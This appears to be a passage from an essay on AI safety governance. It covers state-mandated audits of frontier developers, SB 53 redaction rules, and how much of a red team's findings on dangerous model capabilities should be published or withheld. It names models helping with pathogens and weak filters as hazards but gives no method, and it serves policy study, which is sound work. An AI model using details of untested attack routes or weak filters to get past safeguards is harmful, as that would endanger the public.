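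The Illinois audits may help with enforcement. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes them as the first any American state has required of large AI developers. But an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its policy without testing the model. If the policy required only a weak test, a clean audit would show only that the company had run it.

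### What should stay secret

Red teams have good reasons to withhold some findings. A convincing example of a model helping with a virus might be what a criminal wants. For a similar reason, OpenAI did not name the products that Astra attacked.

Developers can often publish details of a software flaw once its maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the update, so a promise to publish later makes sense for most hacking results. The same promise could be reckless for results about a pathogen, because nobody can issue a patch for a dangerous biological protocol.

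McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave hazardous details out of their reports, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. The public then has to trust the institute instead of the company, which is an improvement if the institute saw everything and was free to disagree. A useful statement would specify what the institute examined and what it was refused. SB 53's safeguard is weaker. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

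Redactions that protect commercial secrets are harder to judge. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the November redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is partly about safety, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to prepare. But it also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

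A developer can publish most of the checklist without helping anyone build a weapon. This includes the number of chemists on the team, the hours they worked, the marks they gave and the name of whoever edited their report. The list of what the team didn't test is more hazardous, because a detailed account of unexamined routes, or of filters known to be weak, could direct an attacker to them. A developer could publish the broad areas it left out and give the details to an institute or a regulator, but it shouldn't let readers assume that the team tested everything.
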